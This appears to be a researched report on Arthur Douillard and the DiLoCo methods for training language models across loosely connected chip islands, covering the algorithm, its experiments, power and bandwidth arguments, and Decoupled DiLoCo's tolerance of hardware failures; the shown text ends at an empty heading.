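# Arthur Douillard on the future of distributed and decentralized AI training

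## Who Douillard is, what he has said, and how DiLoCo works

A large language model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, over many thousands of small steps. One chip cannot supply enough computation for a big model, so companies split the work among thousands of chips. They normally put those chips in one place and connect them with very fast cables. In this report, distributed training means that one organisation trains a single model across several sites, over links that carry much less data. Decentralized training uses machines that belong to many independent owners.

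Arthur Douillard, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is the lead author of DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), a method for training one language model on groups of chips connected only by slow links. He started out in continual learning, the problem of teaching a vision model new things without erasing what it has already learned. ISIR's *Arthur Douillard*, a publications page from a Paris robotics laboratory, lists his 2022 doctoral thesis on the subject at Sorbonne Université. The bibliography *Arthur Douillard* lists at least 26 of his papers from 2020 to 2025, including four from 2025 on DiLoCo and the older family of methods behind it.

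### The public record

Douillard has said little in public about where training is heading, and much of that little is joint work. By date:

- November 2023, research paper: Douillard, Feng and colleagues, in *DiLoCo* (2023), introduced the method. All nine authors worked at Google DeepMind.
- 2024, conference poster: Douillard, Feng and colleagues presented *DiLoCo* (2024) at a workshop of ICML, a large machine-learning conference.
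- November 2024 to February 2025, social media: Douillard posted about the subject on Bluesky in his own name.
- January 2025, research paper: Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), refined the method so that islands can compute and communicate at once.
- January 2025, press: The Economist reported remarks by Douillard.
- 2025, talk: Douillard closed a workshop on "Modular, Collaborative and Decentralized Deep Learning" at ICLR, another large conference.
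- 23 April 2026, company blog: Douillard, in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), announced a version that keeps training through hardware failures. The byline is "Arthur Douillard and the DiLoCo team".

Two of Douillard's talks offer almost nothing to quote, because neither talk's page has a transcript. The ICLR conference page for his *Closing Remarks* has an empty abstract. An undated announcement from Cohere, an AI company, for a talk on DiLoCo has the paper's abstract and a short biography. According to the biography, he is making training "more collaborative through distributed training", which hints at his motive, but a speaker's biography is a weak basis for a forecast.

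Douillard speaks for himself alone only in his Bluesky posts and his remarks in The Economist, and a journalist chose the words in The Economist. The papers and the blog post present a team's views, and the blog post also presents a company's.

### "Distributed" and "decentralized"

In one of the Bluesky posts, Douillard called a Google method a step "towards decentralized learning". Strictly, that term means training on machines with many independent owners. It is unclear from the phrase alone whether he meant this or training across one company's data centers, since a method that lets distant groups of chips train a model together over slow links is equally useful for both.

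Others in the field use the word just as loosely. In slides from 2025, an engineer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used "distributed training" for work inside one cluster and "decentralized training" for extending the same run to other clusters, whoever owns them. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a paper from Pluralis, which works on decentralized training, distinguishes the terms by ownership instead. Pluralis' researchers place Google's 2026 system among "centralized but highly distributed systems". That is the better description of what Google built, and Douillard himself used "distributed" when writing about Google's data centers in the 2026 post.

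In their 2023 paper, Douillard and colleagues proposed DiLoCo mainly because one huge cluster is hard to build, while several smaller ones might be easier to find. They also mentioned Petals, a system in which volunteers lend their own devices, as a case where the supply of chips varies widely, but they did not run DiLoCo on volunteers' machines.

### Why data-parallel training needs fast links

In data-parallel training, the standard method, every group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works on different data. Each group computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the error on its data. The groups exchange and average their gradients, then apply the average to their copies, so the copies are identical when the next step begins. No group can start that step until it has the average.

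The gradients that the chips exchange are large because they contain one number per parameter. At four bytes a number, a model with 150 million parameters (tiny by current standards) produces a 600-megabyte gradient at every step. Sending that once over a 1 Gbit/s link, roughly the bandwidth assumed between clusters in the Hugging Face slides, takes 4.8 seconds. The computation between exchanges is much faster, taking a few hundred milliseconds in standard training according to Douillard and colleagues. If the chips computed for 0.3 seconds and then waited 4.8 seconds for the gradient to be sent, they would be idle about 94% of the time.

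This arithmetic is rough, since real systems compress data and send some of it while the chips are still computing, but it shows why engineers put the chips in one building. Engineers can reduce the communication by sending less data at each exchange or, as DiLoCo does, by exchanging data less often.

### The algorithm

DiLoCo groups the chips into *k* islands, each with its own share of the data. Chips within an island have fast links to each other, but the links between islands may be slow. Training runs in rounds.

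At the start of round *t*, every island copies the shared model, whose parameters are θ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾. Each island then trains its copy for *H* inner steps, typically 500. The inner optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, is AdamW, the usual choice for language models. It scales each parameter's step using running averages of that parameter's recent gradients. The islands don't communicate during these steps, and their parameters diverge.

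After *H* steps, each island subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, and the islands average the differences:

$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_i^{(t)}\right)$$

Here θᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ is island *i*'s model at the end of the round. Douillard and colleagues call Δ⁽ᵗ⁾ the outer gradient because the next step uses it like an ordinary gradient, though it combines hundreds of updates.

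The outer step applies Δ⁽ᵗ⁾ to the shared model. The obvious choice would be to subtract it whole, which replaces the shared model with the plain average of the islands' models. DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum instead. This optimizer keeps a running total *m* of past changes, so that a direction in which the islands keep moving builds up speed. In its common form:

$$m^{(t)} = \mu\, m^{(t-1)} + \Delta^{(t)}, \qquad \theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \eta\left(\Delta^{(t)} + \mu\, m^{(t)}\right)$$

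with η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9 in the 2023 experiments. Suppose a single parameter starts at 1.00 and two islands move it to 1.10 and 1.20. Then Δ is −0.15. Plain averaging would set the parameter to 1.15, while the first Nesterov step takes it to about 1.20, past the average. Every island then copies the new shared model and the next round begins.

With the same rough figures as before, 500 inner steps take two and a half minutes, and the 4.8 seconds of sending add about 3%. The islands send as much data per exchange as data-parallel training does, but 500 times less often.

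Most of DiLoCo's parts are old. It descends from federated learning, in which machines such as phones train on their own data and share only model updates. DiLoCo becomes Federated Averaging, the classical algorithm of that field, if the outer optimizer is plain gradient descent. It becomes ordinary data-parallel training if *H* = 1 and the inner optimizer is plain gradient descent. Researchers had already combined federated learning with Nesterov momentum, though on two copies of a one-layer network that synchronized every 20 steps.

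It was not obvious that this would work after 500 steps of drift. In 2021, Ortiz and colleagues tested related methods on image classifiers and found that quality fell with as few as 8 inner steps and around 16 copies. Douillard and colleagues found that the islands' changes lined up better when rounds were longer. They guess that the random noise of individual steps cancels out over a long round and leaves a common direction.

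### The 2023 experiment

The main test used a model with 150 million parameters and C4, a large collection of web text. Douillard and colleagues first trained the model conventionally for 24,000 steps. Eight workers (the paper's word for islands) then continued for 128 rounds of 500 inner steps, or 64,000 steps each. To make the test harder, the researchers sorted the text into clusters by content and gave each worker a different cluster. They used machines with 16 A100 chips each, not necessarily all in the same region.

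They scored the results by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ln p(x_j \mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. A perplexity of 15 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

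| Continuation after the first 24,000 steps | Compute and data | Time | Exchanges | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker, normal batch | 1× | 1× | none | 16.23 |
| Data-parallel, batch 8 times larger | 8× | 1× | every step | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, 8 workers | 8× | 1× | every 500 steps | 15.02 |
| One worker, 8 times as many steps | 8× | 8× | none | 14.72 |

DiLoCo's surprising headline result was that it beat data-parallel training on the same compute, 15.02 to 15.30, while communicating 500 times less. Two details of the set-up qualify this result. The time column counts steps as a proxy for wall-clock time. The researchers also tuned the outer optimizer but kept a single learning rate for the inner one. The data-parallel run used a batch eight times larger, which often works best with a different learning rate, so it might have done better with tuning.

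The method held up well under varied conditions. Going from an exchange every 50 steps to one every 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Sorting the text by content did no lasting harm compared with distributing it at random. When each worker's update had a 50% chance of being lost at every exchange, perplexity rose by 2.1%. The choice of outer optimizer mattered much more. Plain averaging and Adam (a close relative of AdamW) both did poorly in that role.

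### The limits the researchers stated

In the last row of the table, a single worker took eight times as many steps, with the same compute and the same amount of data as DiLoCo, and did better, reaching 14.72. DiLoCo therefore saves time but learns less from each calculation and each token. Douillard and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to outer updates that in effect use too large a batch.

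A commenter in the forum discussion *intellect 1 release the first globally trained 10b parameter* reads the results more harshly. Eight workers use as much compute in 8,000 steps as one worker uses in 64,000. At that point in the DiLoCo run, perplexity had barely begun to fall from a spike that followed the switch to DiLoCo. The commenter concludes that the experiment cannot show how well eight workers use their compute. This seems right about the comparison with the shorter single-worker run. But the longer single-worker run allows one comparison at equal compute, at the very end of training, and DiLoCo does worse there.

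Adding islands also soon stops helping much. With each worker's number of steps fixed, perplexity fell from 15.18 with 4 workers to 15.02 with 8 and 14.91 with 16, then rose slightly to 14.96 with 64. So 64 workers used eight times the compute of 8 workers to lower perplexity by 0.06. In their ICML 2026 slides for *MuLoCo*, Thérien, Huang and colleagues call the loss of performance with more workers "DiLoCo's biggest problem". They replace AdamW with Muon, an optimizer whose updates differ less between workers, and the *MuLoCo* summary reports better models than DiLoCo's across model sizes.

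The 2023 version also made every island wait for the slowest one, which wastes time when the islands have different chips. Douillard and colleagues left removing this wait to future work, and Decoupled DiLoCo, the 2026 system, removes it.

The models in the paper were also small. The largest had 400 million parameters, while the best language models of the time had about a thousand times more. The researchers expected DiLoCo to do better on larger models, because the islands' changes should interfere less when averaged, and they asked for tests of that hypothesis. Their own evidence for it was slight. DiLoCo's improvement over a single worker was 4.33% at 60 million parameters, 7.45% at 150 million and 7.49% at 400 million, so nearly all of the rise came between the two smallest sizes. The single worker also had an eighth of the compute, so the comparison doesn't show whether DiLoCo would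 keep its lead over data-parallel training as models grew.

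## Why one site may not be enough: power, bandwidth and the forecast

On 31 January 2025, Douillard argued on Bluesky that training will outgrow a single site because better models need more compute, and that much compute is hard to power and connect in one place. New methods can make slow links good enough to connect several sites. He concluded, "The future will be distributed". The 2023 paper had made a more cautious, practical case for using several smaller clusters.

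The Economist reported a stronger forecast from Douillard that month. *Training AI models might not need enormous data centres* (2025) reports that he thinks his approach will eventually become the norm and sees no reason why it would not scale. The article adds, without attributing the view to him, that the most advanced laboratories have no pressing reason to switch yet because they have already built enormous data centers.

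Neither forecast has a date, so it is hard to say what would prove either one wrong. They also need different evidence. If companies join distant sites with very fast cables and keep exchanging gradients at every step, training will have become distributed without DiLoCo becoming the norm.

### Powering one enormous site

Developers' growing demand for compute is the least disputed part of the argument. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 GPUs (the chips most AI companies use), and by the time The Economist published its article, Elon Musk claimed to have 100,000 in one data center. *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, projects that training clusters will reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade if trends continue, which is more than the capacity of the largest power plant in the United States.

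But developers can use more compute without running one bigger synchronized job. In reinforcement learning, copies of a model attempt problems, and developers use the scores to train the model. The copies can work far apart because they send back text and scores, which are tiny compared with gradients. Douillard has said that reinforcement learning is easier to distribute, but that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, still matters. Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a 10-gigawatt cluster to go to reinforcement learning and generating training data, but it models a pure pretraining run because that is the hardest case.

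There is good evidence that power is a constraint. In the United States, requests to connect a load of 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. The head of NextEra, the country's largest utility, said some sites could readily support 1 gigawatt but 5 would "take some work". Even the highest-capacity American transmission lines carry only 6 or 7 gigawatts over long distances. Utilities also hesitate to build for a single huge customer that might go bankrupt. *Improving training time and GPU utilization in geo-distributed language model training*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, lists the availability of peak power among the reasons it is hard to house tens of thousands of GPUs together.

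Epoch AI studied how a company could instead spread a 10-gigawatt cluster across many sites. It picked 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and imagined a data center beside each one, with about 4,800 km of optical fiber connecting them. Epoch AI concluded that the plan is technically feasible. It calls the cluster "decentralized", though one company would run it. It thanks Douillard, among others, for comments, but this does not mean that he endorses the conclusions.

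Although spreading a training run across sites is feasible, Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first and to spread a run out only when they have no other option. A single site has fewer points of failure, needs one set of permits and is simpler to engineer. It also keeps options open, because methods that need little communication still work on one site, and a future method that needs a lot might work only there. The developer Crusoe says its planned 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming could grow to 10 gigawatts. Above 10 gigawatts, Epoch AI thinks companies will prefer several linked sites. The limits on power at a single site therefore support the direction of Douillard's forecast, but they give laboratories no reason to hurry.

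### Streaming DiLoCo: making slow links sufficient

In the original DiLoCo, the link between islands sits idle for hundreds of steps, then carries an update for the whole model at once while the chips wait. In the Streaming DiLoCo paper of January 2025, Douillard and colleagues made three changes to smooth out these bursts.

The islands synchronize the model one fragment at a time, with three layers in each fragment. With two fragments, for example, they exchange one at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250, so each fragment still gets 100 inner steps of separate training between exchanges. A model with 24 layers has eight fragments, so the largest single transfer is an eighth as large as when the islands exchange the whole model at once.

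The islands also keep training while a fragment is in transit. By the time the new shared version arrives, an island's own version has moved on, so the island blends the two:

$$\theta_p \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_p^{\text{local}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_p^{\text{shared}}$$

Here θ_p is fragment *p* and α sets how much of the local version to keep. At α = 0.5, the island takes the midpoint between the local and shared versions. The shared version is out of date when it arrives, but in tests on a model with 500 million parameters, a delay of up to 10 steps raised the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) by less than 0.2%. The researchers recommend a limit of 5 steps because longer delays add little speed.

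The last change shrinks each number in an update to 4 bits, one for its sign and three for its rough size. Compression like this normally degrades the updates. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* describes a common remedy, which is to store what is lost and include it in a later update. Douillard and colleagues found no loss of quality at 4 bits, as long as the islands used full precision to add up the updates they received. Setting some of the values to zero, another way to send less data, worked significantly worse.

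DiLoCo needs 66% more memory than data-parallel training because each island has to hold the last shared version of the model and the outer optimizer's momentum. With streaming, an island needs this extra data on its chips for only one fragment of the model at a time and can keep the rest in ordinary computer memory. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the researchers calculate that this reduces the extra memory needed on the chips to about 2%.

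#### The tests

The researchers trained models with 35 million to 4 billion parameters, using two islands in the main tests. At 1 billion parameters, with 30 steps between exchanges, Streaming DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.48, compared with 2.49 for data-parallel training. With 100 steps between exchanges, Streaming DiLoCo did slightly worse than data-parallel training on the smaller models, but its loss improved faster as model size increased.

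The paper's best-known result, a 400-fold reduction in data exchanged, comes from training a 1-billion-parameter model on up to 250 billion tokens. In the longest run, data-parallel training exchanged 4,418 terabytes and Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11. One would expect this saving from sending updates every 100 steps instead of every step, with 4 bits per number instead of 16. Both models finished with a loss of 2.45.

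This experiment gives little support to The Economist's report that models trained with DiLoCo seem to generalize better to tasks unlike their training. Streaming DiLoCo's model scored slightly higher on two common-sense tests (54.2% against 53.9% on one, 71.4% against 70.5% on the other) but lower on a test of school science questions (41.9% against 44.2%).

The claims about bandwidth rest on weaker evidence than the claims about quality. Douillard and colleagues used a simulator to estimate how fast a link would have to be for chips to spend 95% of their time computing. For models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, data-parallel training needed 100, 200 and 300 Gbit/s respectively, while Streaming DiLoCo needed between 1 and 5 Gbit/s at every size. The researchers acknowledged that this was "only a simulation of what we expect to happen in practice", and that it included the links between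 data centers but not those inside them.

The simulation rests on a sound principle. As a network's layers get wider, computation grows faster than the number of parameters to send. Multiplying two square matrices with *n* rows takes about *n*³ operations, but each matrix contains only *n*² numbers. A larger model therefore spends longer on each step, which leaves more time to send its updates in the background.

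#### The DeepSeek example

In the thread, Douillard used the example of a 671-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Sending every parameter once at 16 bits over a 10 Gbit/s link takes about 18 minutes, ignoring protocol overhead. Data-parallel training would have to do that at every step, which is too slow to be practical. At 4 bits the transfer takes about 4.5 minutes, and with Streaming DiLoCo it happens once every 100 steps.

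If a step takes five seconds, 100 steps take a little over eight minutes, and the islands can fit the whole transfer into that time without pausing training. If they divide the model into 20 fragments, each fragment takes about 13 seconds to send. This delay of roughly three steps is within the recommended limit of five.

DeepSeek's model is a harder case than this suggests because it is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only a small part of the model on each token. It does less calculation per parameter than the models in the simulation, so a step might take less than five seconds and leave less time to send data while the calculation runs.

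Researchers outside Google have since tried training at close to this scale. The newsletter Import AI (2025) describes DiLoCoX, a version of DiLoCo that also overlaps communication with training and compresses the updates. Its developers report pretraining a 107-billion-parameter model over 1 Gbit/s links, 357 times faster than with standard synchronization and with negligible loss of quality. The model's size is more impressive than the speed-up, since few people would use standard synchronization over such a slow link.

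### What splitting a run costs

In 2023 DiLoCo had done worse than a single worker with the same compute, which raised the question of how much compute it wastes. In March 2025 Charles, Teston and six colleagues, with Douillard as last author, examined this much more carefully in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They compared DiLoCo with data-parallel training on models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. Unlike in the 2023 experiment, they tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each method. They also divided a fixed amount of data among the islands, so that adding islands did not add compute. The islands synchronized every 30 steps.

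The percentages below show how DiLoCo's loss differed from data-parallel training's. Lower is better, so a minus sign means that DiLoCo won.

| Parameters | Data-parallel loss | 1 island | 2 islands | 4 islands | 8 islands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

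DiLoCo does better relative to data-parallel training as models grow, whatever the number of islands. Douillard and colleagues had hoped for this in 2023, with much less evidence. Charles and colleagues then fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size. The formulas predicted that DiLoCo with two islands would beat data-parallel training above several billion parameters. When they tested this by training models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, DiLoCo won while cutting communication more than 100-fold.

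With eight islands, loss was still 1.1% higher than with data-parallel training, and even small improvements in loss take a lot of compute. Data-parallel training reached a loss of 2.460 at 1.3 billion parameters and 2.326 at 2.4 billion. Interpolating between those results suggests, as a rough estimate, that a developer could have matched the eight-island model on one site with about a fifth less compute. The penalty would probably be smaller for a larger model.

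Even with a single island, DiLoCo beat data-parallel training at every model size. A single island has no others to exchange updates with, so the gain came from DiLoCo's outer step, which it still applied every 30 steps. Some of DiLoCo's advantage therefore comes from a better optimizer, which a company can use just as well in one building. At 2.4 billion parameters, loss was 0.3% higher with two islands than with one, and 1.5% higher with eight.

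DiLoCo therefore does waste compute in runs with many islands, but the problem is much less serious with two islands and large models. It is unclear how far this trend continues beyond 10 billion parameters, the size of the largest model in the study. In the Streaming DiLoCo paper, Douillard and colleagues called for more work on how to add islands efficiently without adding data.

### Buying faster links instead

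A rich company can also avoid the penalty by paying for a faster network. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt plan takes this approach, using ordinary data-parallel training for a hypothetical model with 72 trillion parameters. Training would take about 100 days and use about 100 times as much compute as Grok 4, the largest training run at the time of the study.

Each step in the plan takes 4.8 seconds. To keep the slowdown to 5%, the sites have about a quarter of a second to exchange their gradients. A signal covers the 4,800 km of fiber in 24 milliseconds, so distance is not a problem. Bandwidth is the hard part because neighboring sites would need a connection of 6 million Gbit/s, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable.

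Yet Epoch AI puts the cost of this network at $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Streaming DiLoCo could cut the required bandwidth to about 600 Gbit/s, a ten-thousandth of what is planned, by sending 4-bit updates for 72 trillion parameters evenly over 100 steps. But the servers in the plan cost over $150 billion, so if splitting the run among 23 islands wasted even 1% of the servers' work, the waste would cost more than the $410 million network.

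This is a serious problem for the forecast that DiLoCo will become the norm, at least among companies that can lay their own fiber. But Epoch AI warns that getting permits to build across state lines would be complex, and a company using DiLoCo might get by with existing connections. DiLoCo also appeals to groups that can't afford a private network. Google's later work puts more weight on the ability of loosely connected islands to keep going when hardware fails.

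### Where things stand in late 2026

Several companies have trained models across sites or built the networks to do it, mostly with fast links:

- Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby data center buildings, using data-parallel training, according to Epoch AI. The research firm SemiAnalysis had forecast that four Google campuses in Iowa and Nebraska, the farthest about 50 miles from the rest, would form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026.
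- NVIDIA tested a model with 340 billion parameters on about 3,000 GPUs in two data centers roughly 1,000 km apart. Training ran at over 96% of its speed on a single site.
- Microsoft is planning a network of large data centers in different regions for distributed training, and its Wisconsin site alone is due to use multiple gigawatts.
- WhiteFiber, a smaller cloud company, has joined two GPU clusters 52 miles apart, as StorageReview's *WhiteFiber’s Project Redwood Links Two H200 Clusters Into One 111.2 Tbps Supercluster* reports. Its link is more than 20,000 times as fast as the 5 Gbit/s at the top of Streaming DiLoCo's simulated range.

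These cases support the prediction that training will be distributed, but they are much weaker evidence for the prediction about DiLoCo, Douillard's own method, because none of them is a flagship model trained with it.

Google's own research is the best evidence that it takes slow links seriously. In April 2026 Douillard announced that Decoupled DiLoCo had trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. That is about the bandwidth needed in the 2025 simulation, but this run used a real network, though the model was small by 2026 standards. Google has also released Streaming DiLoCo in MaxText, its open-source software for training language models, so outside developers can use the method without rebuilding it from the paper. The release does not show that Google trains its Gemini models this way.

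## Hardware failures, idle chips and mixed hardware: the case made in 2026

Faster links and smaller updates ease the bandwidth problem, but every group of chips still has to wait for the slowest one. In early 2025, Douillard posted about breaking this "lockstep synchronization". He also posted about a remark by Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, in Patel's interview *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer*. The remark was about asynchronous training, in which groups of chips carry on without waiting for one another. Douillard had already co-written a 2024 paper on an asynchronous form of DiLoCo.

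By April 2026 this had become the main argument. In the company blog post, Douillard wrote that keeping identical chips in near-perfect step is "highly effective for today's state-of-the-art models" but becomes a serious logistical problem as training grows. In the paper behind the post, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) went further. They predicted that where links and hardware are both unreliable, training that prioritizes availability "will shift from advantageous to necessary". The forecast is the team's, though Douillard is the first of the paper's four leads.

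### Why large clusters stop so often

A chip that fails once a year sounds reliable, but a large cluster has a great many of them. If chips fail independently, the average time between failures somewhere in the cluster is

$$T_{\text{cluster}} = \frac{T_{\text{chip}}}{N}$$

where *N* is the number of chips. At one failure per chip per year, a cluster of 150,000 chips has a failure every three and a half minutes. With 1.2 million chips, it has one every 26 seconds.

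In data-parallel training, each of these failures stops every chip. Engineers can limit the damage with elasticity, which means dropping the group of chips that contains the failed one and continuing with the rest. But the whole cluster still pauses for tens of seconds while it reconfigures, and at 1.2 million chips the next failure may occur before the pause ends.

The researchers compare the choice to the CAP theorem, under which a networked computer system must give up either consistency (every machine sees the same data) or availability (the system keeps answering) when the network splits. In training, consistency means that every chip works from the same version of the model, and availability means that training continues when hardware fails. Data-parallel training preserves consistency, while Decoupled DiLoCo lets the versions differ a little so that training can continue. Only experiments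 can show how much this inconsistency harms the model.

### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

The system divides the cluster into islands, usually eight, which the paper calls learners. Unlike the islands in earlier versions, a learner never waits for the others. The learners exchange fragments of the model, as in Streaming DiLoCo. One of the 24 fragments is scheduled for exchange at each step, so each fragment is scheduled once every 24 steps.

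A central synchronizer, which runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips, holds the shared version of the model. It handles each fragment as follows:

1. The learners report how many steps they have taken, and how many tokens they have processed, since they last received the fragment.
2. The synchronizer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. In most of the experiments the quorum was one, so a single working learner could keep the run going.
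3. It then waits a little longer, for a "grace window", so that slower learners can join in.
4. It collects the fragment from the learners that reported and merges their changes, giving some learners more weight than others.
5. It applies DiLoCo's outer step and sends out the result. Each learner overwrites its own version of the fragment when the new one arrives.

The grace window costs no training time because it uses time that the synchronizer has to spare. A learner expects the new fragment two steps after the exchange begins, so the spare time is

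$$t_{\text{spare}} = 2\,t_{\text{step}} - (t_{\text{quorum}} + t_{\text{sync}})$$

Suppose a step takes 5 seconds, reaching the quorum takes 1 second, and merging and sending take 3. The synchronizer then has 6 seconds to spare and can use most of them to wait for latecomers.

The weight of each learner's contribution depends on the tokens it has processed:

$$w = \text{tokens} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{steps}}$$

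Say a healthy learner takes 24 steps of a million tokens each. A slow learner that takes only 12 such steps gets half as much weight. A learner that has lost half its chips might take all 24 steps but process only half a million tokens in each. It gets a quarter of the healthy learner's weight, because it has processed half as much data and the formula also gives less weight to updates from smaller batches.

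Merging is also harder with many learners, because their changes point in nearly perpendicular directions and averaging them shrinks the result. The plain average of eight changes is only about a third as long as each one. The researchers therefore average the lengths and directions separately for most of the model. With 16 learners and a 2-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on vision tests from 28.2% to 33.6%. The benefit was less consistent with eight learners.

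When a learner fails, the others keep training. If it has been away for long, it copies the current state from a healthy learner when it returns and catches up on the updates it missed. This flexibility makes the result depend on chance differences in timing, so engineers can't reproduce a fault just by rerunning the same settings. The synchronizer keeps a log of events that lets them replay a run exactly.

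### What the simulated failures show

The researchers measured goodput, the share of allotted cluster time spent on useful training steps. They deployed on the order of a thousand chips because they did not have a million to test, and used a simulator to generate failures for much larger clusters, assuming one failure per chip per year.

| Simulated chips | 150,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
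|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One learner, no elasticity | 72% | 57% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| One learner, with elasticity | 88% | 80% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| Eight learners | 98% | 96% | 94% | 88% | 80% |

A single learner here is ordinary data-parallel training. The blog post's chart compares 88% with 27%, but the 27% is for a system that cannot continue on fewer chips. Google had already described elastic training in its Gemini 2.5 report, so the elastic figure of 58% is the fairer baseline. The table also supports the researchers' rule of thumb that *M* learners do about as well as one learner with *M* times fewer chips. Eight learners with 1.2 million chips reach 88%, the same as one elastic learner with 150,000.

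The failure rate matters a lot, and the researchers call theirs aggressive. Evidence from a real cluster suggests that it is too high for current hardware. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's cluster in Ohio, where training runs averaged about 47,000 GPU hours between interruptions. The simulation assumes one failure per chip per year, or one every 8,760 chip hours. At Meta's rate, a run on 1.2 million GPUs would be interrupted about every 2.4 minutes, roughly as often as one on 220,000 chips in the simulation. Going by the table, one elastic learner would then reach 80% to 88% goodput and eight learners 96% to 98%. This conversion between different kinds of hardware is crude, but it reduces the advantage of eight learners from 30 percentage points to perhaps 10 or 15.

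Meta is also pursuing the opposite design, with plans to expand the cluster to roughly a million GPUs, "all functioning in lockstep". It reports goodput above 85% in pretraining. Lee and colleagues say that firmware fixes have since raised the average to more than 54,000 GPU hours. Better hardware is therefore an alternative to decoupling, but the formula above still applies, so a cluster that keeps growing will eventually cancel out the gain.

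Goodput also leaves out how much the model learns from each step. Epoch AI estimates that in the original DiLoCo, going from one island to eight was like cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Raising goodput from 58% to 88% is also a gain of about 1.5 times, so a penalty that large would cancel it. The case for Decoupled DiLoCo therefore depends on whether its models are as good.

### The models Google actually trained

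According to the blog post, versions of Gemma 4 models that Google trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for versions trained with data-parallel training.

In the paper's most demanding test, Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a real 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens while injecting the failures that the simulator had generated for 1.2 million chips. The model averaged 69.8% on text tests and 58.6% on vision tests, compared with 70.1% and 58.7% for a data-parallel model trained without failures. The method also worked on a mixture-of-experts model.

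The match was less exact in shorter runs. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on 72 billion tokens scored 47.2% on vision tests with Decoupled DiLoCo and 49.3% with data-parallel training. At 9 billion parameters and 141 billion tokens, the scores were 55.3% and 56.2%. Text scores were slightly higher with Decoupled DiLoCo in both cases. A 2-billion-parameter model trained for much longer, on 1.3 trillion tokens, scored higher on both text and vision with Decoupled DiLoCo. These averages can shift by almost a point for no obvious reason, so the safest reading is that any loss of quality is small and probably fades with longer training. This may not hold with more learners, since quality fell slightly with 16.

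The 12-billion-parameter run tested the effect of distance between learners rather than hardware failures. Google spread eight learners across the United States, with three in the West, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. Training over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s was about as fast as with all eight learners in one data center, because each exchange finished within a single training step.

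According to the blog post, the run was also more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization. In the paper, the researchers call that comparison "somewhat contrived" because they gave data-parallel training only the minimum bandwidth available, and anyone planning a large data-parallel run would reserve more. The post's chart of required bandwidth, 0.84 Gbit/s against 198 Gbit/s, comes from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centers with one-second steps. The lower figure also relies on shrinking updates to 4 bits.

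### Using idle and older chips

The blog post gives two more reasons to decouple training. Douillard writes that the system can use spare compute wherever it is, "turning stranded resources into useful capacity". It can also combine chip generations in one run. New chips do not reach every site at the same time, so mixing generations would ease shortages during an upgrade and keep older chips useful for longer.

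To test the first claim, the researchers kept four learners running and added more for part of the time, imitating chips that become free at night. With Decoupled DiLoCo, doubling the number of learners for half of the computation cut training time by 25%, and quadrupling it cut the time by 38%, without lowering benchmark scores. The same doubling made data-parallel training 2% slower, because it had to pause to copy the model to the new chips and then average gradients over slow links. Doing half the work at normal speed and half at double speed takes three quarters of the time, so Decoupled DiLoCo's 25% reduction is what would be expected if adding learners caused no delay. The 38% reduction also matches this ideal case, and a real fleet would probably save less time.

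Other researchers see the same opportunity in scattered company fleets. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (Twelftree, Lemphers and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to schedule DiLoCo's merges on shared infrastructure. As the title implies, a learner that borrows chips from other jobs can't always merge safely on short notice.

The second claim has more direct support. The researchers ran four learners on each of two types of Google chip, where the slowest learner was 18% behind the fastest, and added more random variation in speed. Waiting for all eight learners gave 84% goodput. Without waiting, goodput rose to 100%, but the average vision score fell from 37.6% to 25.7% because the synchronizer was often merging one learner at a time. Adding the grace window, an extra wait for more learners, brought the score back to 37.0% and kept goodput at 100%. The model had only 2 billion parameters and a short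 training run, but the experiment shows that a small quorum is harmful without the grace window.

### Does the damage appear later?

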